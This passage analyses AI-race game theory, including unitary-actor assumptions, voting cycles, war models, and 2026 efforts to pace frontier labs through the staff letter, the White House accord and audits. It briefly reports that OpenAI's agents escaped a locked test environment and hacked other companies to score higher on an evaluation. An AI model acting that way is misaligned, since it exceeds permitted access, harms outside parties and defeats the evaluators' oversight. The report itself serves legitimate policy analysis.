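*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models competition between countries over AI, but without a formal game. It defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. The model's micro, meso and macro scales are mostly measures of equipment rather than levels of players. The micro unit is a cabinet of AI servers, with its chips, electricity and water. The meso unit is a data centre full of cabinets, and the macro scale adds up a whole nation's computing power. A country that controls 6 of the 10 units of computing power it uses would score 0.6 for sovereignty over computing power.

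Clancy and Naugle connect these quantities in a causal loop diagram, where arrows show which quantities increase or reduce others. For example, growth in AI makes electricity scarce, which prompts investment, but new power stations take years to build. If supply falls too far behind, growth stalls. A country with plenty of chips may still run out of power or water for its data centres. The payoff tables in race models don't represent such delays.

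The diagram also shows how each country can try to raise its own limits and lower its rival's, by economic pressure, cyberattack or military force. Clancy and Naugle's example is Iran's attack on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. An attack on a single building can reduce a country's total, so the smaller scales matter even though nobody at those scales makes a decision.

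Nations are the only decision-makers in this model, which makes it single-level despite its three scales. Labs do not bargain with their governments, and staff cannot refuse to work. The model also has no payoffs, and Clancy and Naugle leave a numerical simulation to later work. An analyst can use the diagram to find a country's weak points, but would need a model of the rival's aims to predict whether the rival will attack them.

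## When a lab or a state can be treated as one player

Every lab and every state contains people who disagree, so modelling one as a single player always leaves something out. The omission matters only if it changes the prediction. Sometimes a group acts as one player with suitable payoffs would, and an analyst can safely leave the individuals out of the model.

A group is easiest to treat as one player when its members all want the same thing. If a lab's executives rank the possible outcomes in the same order and can talk to one another, they should settle on the plan that one person with that ranking would choose. If they can't talk, two departments that both want a safety test done can each assume that the other is doing it.

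A group also acts like one player if one person decides and everybody else obeys. A founder who controls most of a lab's votes may come close to this, but the payoffs in the model must then be the founder's, which may differ from the lab's. In *Foreign Policy Analysis and Rational Choice Models*, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that many scholars of foreign policy based their view of the state on European monarchies, where the ruler's wishes could be treated as the national interest. (He is not the Bueno de Mesquita who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*.) Most of today's leaders have to satisfy voters or a circle of powerful supporters. He suggests that President Kennedy knew the missiles in Cuba hardly changed the strategic balance, but risked nuclear war over them to avoid impeachment.

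A modeller can sometimes remove players who want different things by solving the game among them first and putting the result into the upper players' payoffs. The simpler game that remains is called a reduced form. In the export subsidy example, the two firms have exactly one equilibrium for each pair of subsidies, so the governments' payoff table is a reduced form that already accounts for everything the firms will do. The method works only if the lower-level game has a single solution for every choice the upper players could make, and only if that game stays the same. If the firms began to compete on price, the same subsidies would produce different profits and the table would be wrong.

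Even a divided group can have one set of payoffs if its decision rule is fixed. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, show how to calculate those payoffs. They convert each member's utility, or strength of preference, into a probability of approving a project, then combine the probabilities according to the organisation's rule. From the result, they work out what utility a single decision-maker would need to approve projects at the same rate.

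Suppose a lab has one executive who is keen on a risky training run and one who is wary of it. A standard formula for such choices, the logistic curve, gives these figures:

| Who decides | Chance of approval | Utility that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Keen executive alone | 88% | 2 |
| Wary executive alone | 27% | −1 |
| Both must approve | 24% | −1.2 |
| Either can approve | 91% | 2.3 |

A lab that needs both executives to sign is slightly more cautious than the more cautious of them, and a lab that needs only one signature is slightly more reckless than the more reckless of them. Averaging the two utilities would give 0.5, which describes neither lab. Csaszar and Eklund conclude that analysts can keep treating firms as single actors if they give them more realistic preferences. But the method assumes that each member's chance of approving depends only on that member's own view, so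 it leaves out the bargaining in Allison's Model III, where an official might accept one project in return for another.

### A leader facing an election

In Roussel and colleagues' model of two equally capable states, a mutual pause is stable if losing control of AI would harm each state by more than about 1.59 times the value of a safe victory. If the true harm, C, is 3, a state's expected payoff is 0.5 when both pause and about 0.33 when it races alone, so neither has a reason to break a pause, though mutual racing is also stable.

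Now suppose each country's leader faces an election and counts only 40 per cent of the cost, because voters would reward a lead in AI straight away, while a disaster would probably come after the vote. The leader counts a cost of 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, which is below the threshold. Racing alone is worth about 0.55 to the leader, compared with 0.5 for a mutual pause, so only racing remains stable. At the true cost, each country then expects −0.025, instead of the 0.5 it would get from a mutual pause.

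One such leader is enough to cause a race, because a rival who counts the full loss of 3 would still rather race than pause alone. The result also requires the leader to discount losses more than gains. A leader who counted only 40 per cent of both would still see a loss three times as large as the gain, and could keep to a pause.

A defender of single-level models can reply that this is still a single-level game and the modeller only has to enter 1.2 for C instead of 3. Roussel and colleagues allow for this, since they write that states decide according to their perception of the cost and suggest letting each state have its own belief about it.

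A critic can reply that somebody has to know the correction, and that it changes when policy does. Suppose a new law requires labs to report every serious loss-of-control incident within days. Voters would hear about more of the danger before the election, and the leader might count 60 per cent of the cost instead of 40. The leader's perceived cost, C, would rise from 1.2 to 1.8, and a mutual pause would become stable if the other leader's perceived cost were also above 1.59. An analyst who had inferred a C of 1.2 from past behaviour and kept using it would wrongly predict that the law could not affect the race. A defender can enter 1.8 afterwards, but predicting that number would have required studying the election.

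Researchers who study war have faced the same problem. Bueno de Mesquita describes a 1994 model by James Fearon in which leaders suffer political damage at home if they make a threat and then back down. Fearon assumed that this damage was greater in democracies. In 1998, Alastair Smith built a model that derived the damage instead of assuming it, and found that it could make democratic leaders more or less likely to go to war, depending on the conditions. Bueno de Mesquita also cites research showing that election dates and rules strongly influence when democratic leaders go to war, so an analyst who ignored elections would miss part of the explanation.

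### Majorities that go in circles

Some groups have no collective payoffs for a modeller to correct. Suppose three equally strong factions decide a country's AI policy by majority vote. They can choose to race, audit (continue under outside inspection) or pause.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Race | Audit | Pause |
| Regulators | Audit | Pause | Race |
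| Security officials | Pause | Race | Audit |

The security officials would like everybody to stop. If that is impossible, they would rather race than let inspectors see the country's secrets.

Racing beats auditing by two votes to one, with the support of industry and the security officials. Auditing beats pausing by two to one, with the support of industry and the regulators. But pausing also beats racing by two to one, with the support of the regulators and the security officials. No single player's payoffs could represent these preferences, because racing would need a higher payoff than auditing, auditing a higher payoff than pausing, and pausing a higher payoff than racing.

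The result depends on the order of the votes. If the factions first choose between racing and auditing, racing wins and then loses to pausing. If they first choose between auditing and pausing, auditing wins and then loses to racing. The option that enters last always wins if every faction votes sincerely, but factions that think ahead can change this. If pausing enters last, industry can see that a first-round vote for racing will lead to a pause, so it does better to vote for auditing, which then beats pausing. To predict the country's policy, an analyst needs to know the order of the votes and how far ahead each faction looks.

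This is the Condorcet paradox. The lecture notes *Domestic Politics and Social Choice* use it to question whether a country has a national interest, and warn that an analyst may find a group's choices completely unpredictable. They also cover a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that changing the voting rule does not remove the problem in general. The theorem applies when there are at least three options and the rule must meet two mild conditions: the group prefers one option to another whenever every member does, and its ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. The only rule that can then turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking is one that always follows the same person's preferences.

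Many real disputes do not produce cycles. If the security officials ranked auditing above racing, auditing would beat both alternatives, and an analyst could treat the country as a single player with the regulators' ranking. Cycles are ruled out whenever the options lie on one scale, such as from strict to lax, and nobody ranks the middle option last. When there is a cycle, a fixed chain of command can also help. If the same minister always sets the order of votes and the factions vote sincerely, the minister gets whatever outcome he or she wants and can stand in for the country.

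Putnam's ratifiers avoid cycles in another way. They can only accept or reject a deal, and majority preferences cannot cycle between two options. But cycles can return at an earlier stage. Earnest (2006), in *Preference Cycling in International Institutions*, points out that negotiators also have to work out one another's preferences among more than two options. If three votes within a year moved a country's position on AI from racing to pausing to auditing, its rivals might wrongly suspect bad faith.

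### When a modeller cannot solve the lower game first

A reduced form also fails if the lower game has several solutions. In the earlier example, the government loses 1 in political support for each unit of a fine on racing. A fine of 2.1 leaves it 2.9 better off whether or not the labs trust each other. A fine of 1.1 leaves it 3.9 better off if the labs trust each other enough to pace, but 1.1 worse off if they don't. The smaller fine is the better choice only if the chance of trust is above 80 per cent.

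A modeller could put an estimate of that chance into the government's payoffs and leave the labs out. But the government might change that chance by bringing the labs' executives together, or by announcing that it expects both labs to pace. A modeller who wants to study such moves has to keep the labs in the model.

Private information causes a different problem. Suppose one state counts the full cost of 3 but doesn't know whether the other state's leader counts all of it or only 40 per cent. A leader who counts all of it will pause if the first state does, while one who counts 40 per cent will race regardless. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the first state should pause only if it thinks the other leader is more than about 48 per cent likely to count the full cost.

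A modeller who replaced this doubt with an average would get the wrong answer. If the chance is 40 per cent, the other leader's average perceived cost is 1.92. That is above 1.59, so a mutual pause is stable in the simpler model, although the first state would race. Game theorists can represent this doubt without adding a level, by giving one player several possible sets of payoffs. They still need to examine the other state's internal workings to find out how likely each set is.

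Sometimes outsiders do not know who is acting as a unit. American officials may be unsure whether two Chinese labs are competing or following a common plan, and Chinese officials may wonder the same about American labs. The concept of agency equilibrium covers this case. In this model, chance determines which players act together. Those players know they are acting together, while outsiders may know only the odds. In equilibrium, no person or group acting as a unit can gain by changing its own strategy.

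Suppose three firms compete on quantity, and profit per unit is 12 minus their total output. If all three are independent, each produces 3. If two form a cartel, the cartel produces 4 in total and the third firm also produces 4. If the third firm thinks there is an even chance of a secret cartel, it produces about 3.5 whether or not one exists. When there is no cartel, this suspicion raises total output from 9 to about 9.2. If speed in AI works like output, a lab could speed up because it suspects its rivals of coordinating to slow down.

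The same kind of doubt can make a good outcome more likely. Suppose three labs choose between a strict safety standard and a weak one. A lab gets 2 if at least one other lab joins it in choosing the strict standard, 1 if at least one other joins it in choosing the weak standard, and nothing if it is alone. All three could be stuck with the weak standard, because a lab that switched alone would get nothing. But two labs with a private agreement would choose the strict one. If each lab thinks the chance that the other two have such an agreement is above one in three, the strict standard is its better choice whatever the other two would do without an agreement. All three then choose it, even if no agreement exists.

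Agency equilibrium assumes that each player belongs to only one unit at a time, but labs compete with one another while also lobbying the government that sets their payoffs. With a fine of 2.1, both labs pace and get 3 each. A modeller who solves the labs' race first, taking the fine as given, might enter that result in the government's payoffs and would miss the labs' incentive to lobby for exemptions. A lab with an exemption could race while its rival, still subject to the fine, paced. It would get 4 instead of 3, so it would spend up to 1 on lobbying for the exemption. The rival has the same incentive. If both succeed, they return to the original race and get 2 each, minus what they spent on lobbying.

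### Experiments with groups

Economists routinely treat households and firms as individuals, although both are usually groups, and firms often consist of several overlapping groups. Charness and Sutter make this observation in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012), as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012). Their paper reviews experiments comparing decisions by small groups with decisions by individuals.

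Charness and Sutter found that groups are more likely than individuals to make the choices that standard game theory predicts. This gives some support to single-level models, because the selfish, calculating player they assume may describe a committee better than it describes a person.

Research on competition between groups is discouraging for anyone who hopes to avoid a race. The standard prediction in a one-round prisoner's dilemma is already that both players race. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in situations where participants had reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Groups were generally more competitive with each other than individuals were, which the review attributes to greater fear and greed.

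The difference was larger when the conflict of interest was severe, when participants could communicate freely, and when each group made a joint decision instead of letting its members decide separately. All three conditions seem to apply to the leadership of rival labs or states. An analyst who imagines the players in the race table as two sensible people may therefore underestimate how readily two organisations would race.

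The difference was smaller when the experimenters made the opponent reciprocate than when they made it always cooperate. In Goren and Bornstein's experiment, too, the teams that made peace retaliated consistently. A lab or state that matches a rival organisation's restraint or racing may therefore get more cooperation from it than one that always holds back.

These experiments test single-level models under favourable conditions. Group members typically share the winnings and can talk to one another, which already makes it reasonable to treat them as one player. The results provide little evidence about a cabinet whose ministers want different policies, or a lab whose founder and engineers have very different stakes in it.

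### Tests on the history of war

*War and Reason* (Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman 2008, first published in 1992) compared a model of international disputes without domestic politics to a version that included it. In the game, as Gilligan's review describes it, each of two countries can make a demand. A country can accept the status quo, give in to the other's demand or make a counter-demand. If both make demands, each then decides whether to use force. They negotiate if neither does and go to war if both do. If only one uses force, the other capitulates.

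Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman compared two versions of their international interaction game. In the first, leaders consider only the international situation. In the second, domestic politics also shapes leaders' goals and penalises some of their choices. They concluded that the second version fitted history better. *A Cross-Validation of Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's International Interaction Game* (Bennett and Stam, 2000) reports that the original evidence was 707 observations, each covering a pair of European countries in one year between 1816 and 1970.

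The political scientist Phil Arena points out on the blog Duck of Minerva that both versions treat states as unitary actors. The domestic version changes how much leaders value certain outcomes, but nobody else inside the state makes a decision. The book therefore compared two single-level games with different payoffs. Its result suggests that domestic politics matters, as critics of single-level models say, but also that correcting the payoffs may be enough to represent it, as defenders say.

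The correction was also open to dispute. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman assumed that using force does a leader more political harm at home when victory is more likely, reasoning that people dislike bullying a weaker country. Gilligan considers this one of the most questionable assumptions in the book. Russett (1995), in *Processes of Dyadic Choice for War and Peace*, also finds it poorly defended and says the book stops short of a theory of how domestic politics affects the decision to use force. A model that included voters could have derived this harm from their preferences, though it would have needed assumptions about the voters instead.

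Bennett and Stam extended the test to the whole world from 1816 to 1984. They found support for the theory among pairs of countries with a realistic chance of conflict, but a less clear relationship among all pairs. *A universal test of an expected utility theory of war* (2000) examined the domestic version and found a similar pattern. The model's predictions were related to what countries did, even after controlling for other influences, but the effects were smaller when the test included every pair.

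Bennett and Stam's later results by region, which Arena discusses, were much less favourable. The model did reasonably well in Europe and somewhat less well in the Middle East and Asia. In the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa, conflict was less common when the model predicted war than when it did not. Bennett and Stam concluded that the model assumes Western preferences.

Arena considers it more likely that leaders in those two regions were playing a different game. Their countries had fewer than half as many wars with other states as Europe did, but roughly as many civil wars. A leader whose main danger is a rebellion at home may do things that make no sense in a game with only foreign rivals. If so, leaving domestic players out of the model is a bigger error than getting the leaders' payoffs wrong. Arena bases this interpretation on broad regional patterns and has not tested it against the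 cultural explanation.

Signorino (1999), in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, raises a problem for both sides. The usual statistical methods do not represent each country's choice as depending on how it expects the other to respond. Using simulated data, Signorino showed that these methods can lead researchers to misjudge a factor's influence. When he reanalysed the *War and Reason* game with a method that allows for strategic choice, he found "at best modest empirical support" for it. A model's apparent success or failure can therefore depend partly on the statistical method used to test it.

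Bueno de Mesquita regards the peace between democracies as the strongest evidence for modelling politics inside the state. Democracies often fight autocracies but rarely fight each other, and he argues that models of unitary states cannot explain why. His explanation is that a democratic leader has to please many voters and so is unlikely to stay in office after losing a war, while an autocrat can survive a defeat by continuing to pay a small group of supporters. Democratic leaders should therefore start only wars they are nearly certain to win, and two rivals can hardly both be nearly certain of winning the same war. He cites a finding that democracies won 93 per cent of the wars they started over two centuries, compared with about 60 per cent for autocracies.

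A single-level game could reproduce this pattern if it made defeat worse for democracies. But Bueno de Mesquita's theory explains why defeat is worse for them and predicts how this should change with the number of people whose support a leader needs. An analyst of AI policy might likewise be able to predict which governments will take the full harm of a disaster into account, but there would be much less evidence to check the prediction, because wars are far more common than losses of control over AI.

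### The price of another level

Researchers have learned a good deal about war from models that treat each state as one player. Bueno de Mesquita credits Fearon with showing that rational states should go to war only if at least one of three conditions holds: they have different information, they cannot trust each other's promises, or they are fighting over something they cannot divide. Otherwise, because war destroys lives and resources, some deal would leave both sides better off. Researchers identified these conditions without modelling voters or generals, and diplomats can look for them in a dispute. Bueno de Mesquita adds that the cause of a war may still lie inside the state, because leaders can gain personally from a war that harms their country.

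*Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad* (Brehm and Gates, 2015) describes a similar choice in research on government agencies. Treating an agency as a single actor can give a powerful account of its overall performance, but it hides the agency's internal conflicts. Brehm and Gates prefer to model the individuals because the mechanisms are then specific and other researchers can verify them.

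That argument is persuasive when researchers can observe the individuals. They can count the cases an official handles, but they cannot easily observe how much of the harm from a possible catastrophe a president takes into account. The election adds a parameter for each leader to the five in Roussel and colleagues' model, and each leader's doubts about the other add at least two more. If the true harm could be from 2 to 4, and a leader might count from 30 to 60 per cent of it, the harm as the leader perceives it could be from 0.6 to 2.4. The threshold of 1.59 is within that range, so researchers cannot use the richer model to predict whether a pause would hold.

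More numbers also give modellers more freedom to reach the answer they want. One who favours a treaty could choose 60 per cent, one who opposes it could choose 30, and few readers could show that either was wrong. A modeller could also keep adding to the model indefinitely. A commenter on Arena's post predicted that critics given a model with players inside the state would next ask where those players' preferences came from.

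But leaving a number out does not remove the uncertainty. A modeller who estimates the harm to the country and uses that figure for the leader has assumed that the leader counts 100 per cent of it. That assumption is as hard to check as an assumption of 40 per cent. The single-level model looks more precise only because the assumption is unstated and readers are less likely to notice it.

The two sides could settle some cases by first working out how precisely they need to know the share of the true cost that each leader counts. If the true cost is 3, a mutual pause is stable as long as each leader counts at least 53 per cent of it. Good evidence that both count nearly all of it would make a model of the election unnecessary. If the evidence suggests a share between 30 and 60 per cent, the prediction depends on domestic politics, and an analyst would learn more by studying the leaders' positions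 at home than by refining the international game.

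## How the models fit the attempts of 2026 to slow frontier AI

Between July and December 2026, AI company staff, chief executives, state lawmakers, consumers and national governments all took steps that could affect how fast the leading labs develop AI. A model with only firms or only national governments can explain some of these steps, but others involve people it leaves out. It is harder to say whether anyone using either kind of model would have expected these steps.

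Pressure to slow down had been building since the spring. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed on 7 April that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on an evaluation.

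### A request to slow down together

A week later, on 28 July, employees of several labs published "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces in full. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. In Tsebelis's terms, they were trying to change the rules of the game.

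Reports give different totals because the list kept growing. A copy that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, and Willison reported 1,324 a few days later.

Axios called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma because a lab that slows down alone could lose to its rivals, but that is also true in a stag hunt. A lab that knew its rivals were pacing would still race in a prisoner's dilemma but would pace too in a stag hunt, and the statement doesn't show which the labs would do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that pacing was "in everyone's interest", which also fits both games.

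*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing in September, and that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Models of rival firms would predict this, because each lab does badly by slowing alone but all of them may do better by slowing together. In that paper's model, firms can pace without government help if the danger is high enough and they can see each other's progress. The staff asked for help partly because the world lacks the tools to pace deliberately, which fits the version of the model where firms hide their capabilities.

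Altman also said that the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, no lab would pause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader may slow down alone when the hazard is very high. A less dramatic explanation is that a lab whose agents hack other companies risks lawsuits and lost customers, so it has a reason to stop and fix the problem whatever its rivals do. This harm falls mostly on the lab responsible, unlike the shared hazard in most race models.

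A sceptic could argue that the chief executives support a slowdown because it would raise their firms' profits, whether or not AI is dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. In the earlier example of two firms competing on quantity, each earns 16 when both produce 4 but would earn 18 if both produced 3, so they would like to cut output together even if their product were perfectly safe. To distinguish this motive from concern about safety, an analyst could ask whether the labs would accept a limit that reduced their profits or made it easier for new competitors to enter.

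The staff are harder to fit into a model of firms. Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 267 did so anonymously, which suggests that many feared personal repercussions even for signing a joint statement. The researcher Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, estimated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. His estimates use LinkedIn staff counts, which probably include many employees who do not work on frontier models.

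Fortune (2026) reported that senior executives also signed the statement, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. A model that treated each of those labs as one player would have left out little that mattered here. Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, was missing from the signatures, yet Musk supported pacing in September. The signatures would therefore have been a poor guide to what each chief executive would say.

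A lab's internal structure matters more when its members disagree. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A model that treats each lab as a single player can represent the executives' decision but not the warnings they dismissed.

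### When pacing looks like a cartel

On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to slow development together. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Two weeks later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

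A game whose only players are labs contains no courts or customers, so nobody could have used one to predict the lawsuit. A modeller can still add the lawsuit's effect to a single-level model as a penalty. In the earlier stag hunt with a common hazard of 1.5, a lab whose rival paces gets 3 by pacing and 2.5 by racing. If coordinated pacing carries an expected legal penalty of more than 0.5, racing becomes the better choice. To estimate the penalty, the modeller needs to study the law and the people who use it.

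When Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed the July statement, he said that a slowdown would raise "a host of eg antitrust issues". To foresee this, he needed to know only that competition law applies to labs, so the lawsuit is weak evidence that analysts need an elaborate multi-level model.

Government is not a single player, since state lawmakers were asking the labs to coordinate while federal law exposed the labs to a lawsuit for doing so. Gan notes that US Justice Department guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting, which weighs benefits against harm to competition. Gan's model supports treating a standard for pacing research differently from an agreement on prices or output, but it does not prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

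### A hotline and a refusal

On 25 September, the White House published the results of Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting due by November. They also agreed to open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

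By 2 October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The dialogue seems to fit the Trust world of Roussel and colleagues, in which both states would prefer a mutual pause but need reassurance about each other. It would also fit two states that fully intend to race, because they would want a hotline in case either mistook an AI accident for an attack. The refusal fits their Preemption world better, in which governments do not fear losing control enough to stop racing. An analyst could therefore treat each government as one player and explain both events by saying that the two countries want to avoid a crisis but at least one of them does not want to slow down.

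A two-level account would attribute the refusal to American politics. Trump may have thought that Congress, the public or his own officials would oppose a deal with China. This explanation would need evidence that he wanted more cooperation than he could get approved, but his public statements do not suggest that he did.

Before the summit, the former official quoted by Goddard said that there was no AI deal to be had. This prediction was right about limits on development, but the official did not specify what the obstacle was.

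### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

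The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies accepted that its measures might one day become law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Amodei called the accord only "a start".

In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race. It leaves each lab free to choose how much computing power to use for capability research, so each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, because they do not cover speed.

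Audits could still make development safer, but the labs would respond by going faster. Gan calculates what would happen if all three labs in the model became safer in one of two ways:

| Change at every lab | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 75% |
| Safety research becomes a quarter more productive, but labs keep the same pace | 50% | 63% |
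| Safety research becomes a quarter more productive, and labs adjust their pace | 61% | 66% |
| Labs raise safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% | 75% | 54% |

When safety research becomes a quarter more productive, the labs' faster pace cancels about a quarter of the gain in safety. For larger improvements, it can cancel up to a third.

The conclusion that the accord does not slow the race follows almost directly from Gan's assumptions, and the model does not cover how well the audits would work. The size of the labs' response to better safety is a more informative result, but it depends on the assumed 75 per cent risk and on how Gan models the contest between labs.

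*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives more reason for optimism, because an auditor who quickly exposed a lab's secret progress would make pacing easier to sustain, even without a speed limit. But Gan notes that the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, and a company's rivals learn nothing from an auditor who reports only to its board. Both papers model only firms, so adding another level would not settle their disagreement. To do that, an analyst would have to find out what the auditors measure and who sees the results.

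Domestic politics may also explain why the accord included audits but left out speed. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) cites a September poll in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good. Local opposition to data centres was also a problem for Republicans before the elections on 3 November.

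Trump also had reasons to avoid strict rules. MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him, received some of its biggest individual donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, and his wife together gave the committee $25 million. A voluntary accord let Trump show worried voters that he was acting without imposing much on the industry. In Tsebelis's terms, a policy that looks weak in the contest over AI safety could be the best choice for a president who is also fighting an election.

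But a president who simply wanted American AI to advance quickly would have signed the same accord. According to Basu, Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and an accord without a speed limit does not threaten that dominance. The two explanations lead to different predictions only when the president's preferences conflict with the political pressure on him.

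There is better evidence that the administration was divided. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Its job included reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). This is a good reason to doubt that the US government had one consistent set of preferences. It also resembles Allison's Model III, in which policy results from bargaining among officials. But an analyst can't predict the result without also knowing what each faction wants and who can overrule it.

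Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force began work in mid-October, told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". One question for a leader–follower game is what the government would do to a lab that ignored the warning. The labs might also be cooperating to avoid a law. Suppose the four layers reduce a lab's payoff by 0.1 and a strict law would reduce it by 0.5. Signing is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the law by more than 20 percentage points. If this is the labs' motive, we would expect them to do just enough to keep Congress and the White House from acting.

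In early December, the six companies set deadlines. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

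### What each model would have had to predict

A multi-level story is easy to fit to these events afterwards, because with players at several levels, somebody's interests will always match the outcome. If Trump had agreed to a speed limit, an analyst could have said that voters forced him to, and if he had refused to sign anything, the analyst could have said that donors were the reason.

Suppose that in August one modeller gave an 80 per cent chance to an accord without a speed limit, and 10 per cent each to a binding limit and to no agreement. A colleague could explain all three outcomes equally well, which amounts to giving each a one-in-three chance. The accord then favours the first modeller by 2.4 to 1. This success counts as evidence because a definite forecast can also fail badly. If the companies had accepted a binding limit, the evidence would have favoured the colleague by 3.3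 to 1.

Single-level modellers can also fit their stories afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is dated 24 September and opens with Amodei's call for pacing, and Gan's paper came out after the accord. Neither counts as having predicted those events. For a fair test, modellers would have had to commit themselves before July to something like this:

| Players in the model | Prediction in advance | Result that would count against it |
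|---|---|---|
| Rival firms | Labs support a joint slowdown, but none slows for long alone | A leading lab slows for many months while close rivals race |
| Rival states | Governments limit AI only if they greatly fear losing control | A government that shows little fear accepts a strict limit |
| A government and those who must approve a deal | A named group blocks an agreement until it gets a named concession | The group gets its concession and still blocks the agreement |
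| A government that sets terms for labs | Labs accept costly controls only when they expect a penalty for refusing | Labs accept costly controls without any such threat |
| Staff within labs | Staff act jointly across labs more than within one lab | Staff at one lab regularly stop projects on their own |

On this test, a model of rival firms would have done fairly well. Chief executives supported a joint slowdown, but the race continued even though OpenAI paused its own training. This was a fairly easy prediction, though, and many people who had never studied game theory would have made it. The accord is weak evidence on whether labs accept burdensome controls without a threat, because nobody yet knows how burdensome the controls will be. Staff acted jointly, but with their employers' support, so their statement was a weak test of staff power.

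The November elections offer a better test because modellers can make their predictions now. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). A modeller who thinks opposition in Congress was the main obstacle to binding rules should expect the new Congress to pass some, while one who thinks the obstacle was the president's own preferences should expect Trump to veto or weaken them. The December deadlines are weak evidence that the election result changed policy, because the task force started its 120-day clock in October.

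Gan's model also implies that if the companies carry out all four layers but nobody limits their speed, their spending on capability research should not fall. A sustained fall at several labs would count against the model, unless a shortage of money or computing power caused it. Outsiders could check this only if labs or their auditors disclosed how the labs used their computing power.

Britain has now become involved too. On 30 November, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always control AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Games with only two states as players cannot represent Britain's role as a mediator.

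The earlier speed-limit example suggests how Britain could matter. There, the ratifier accepted only limits of up to 2 and inspectors could verify only limits of 3 or more, so no deal was possible. If the compact led to inspections that could verify a limit of 2, a deal would become possible without any change in preferences. A modeller who expects the compact to work should therefore say whether it will improve inspections, change what voters want, or do something else. Otherwise almost any later agreement could count as a success for the theory.

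### What happens when people play the race

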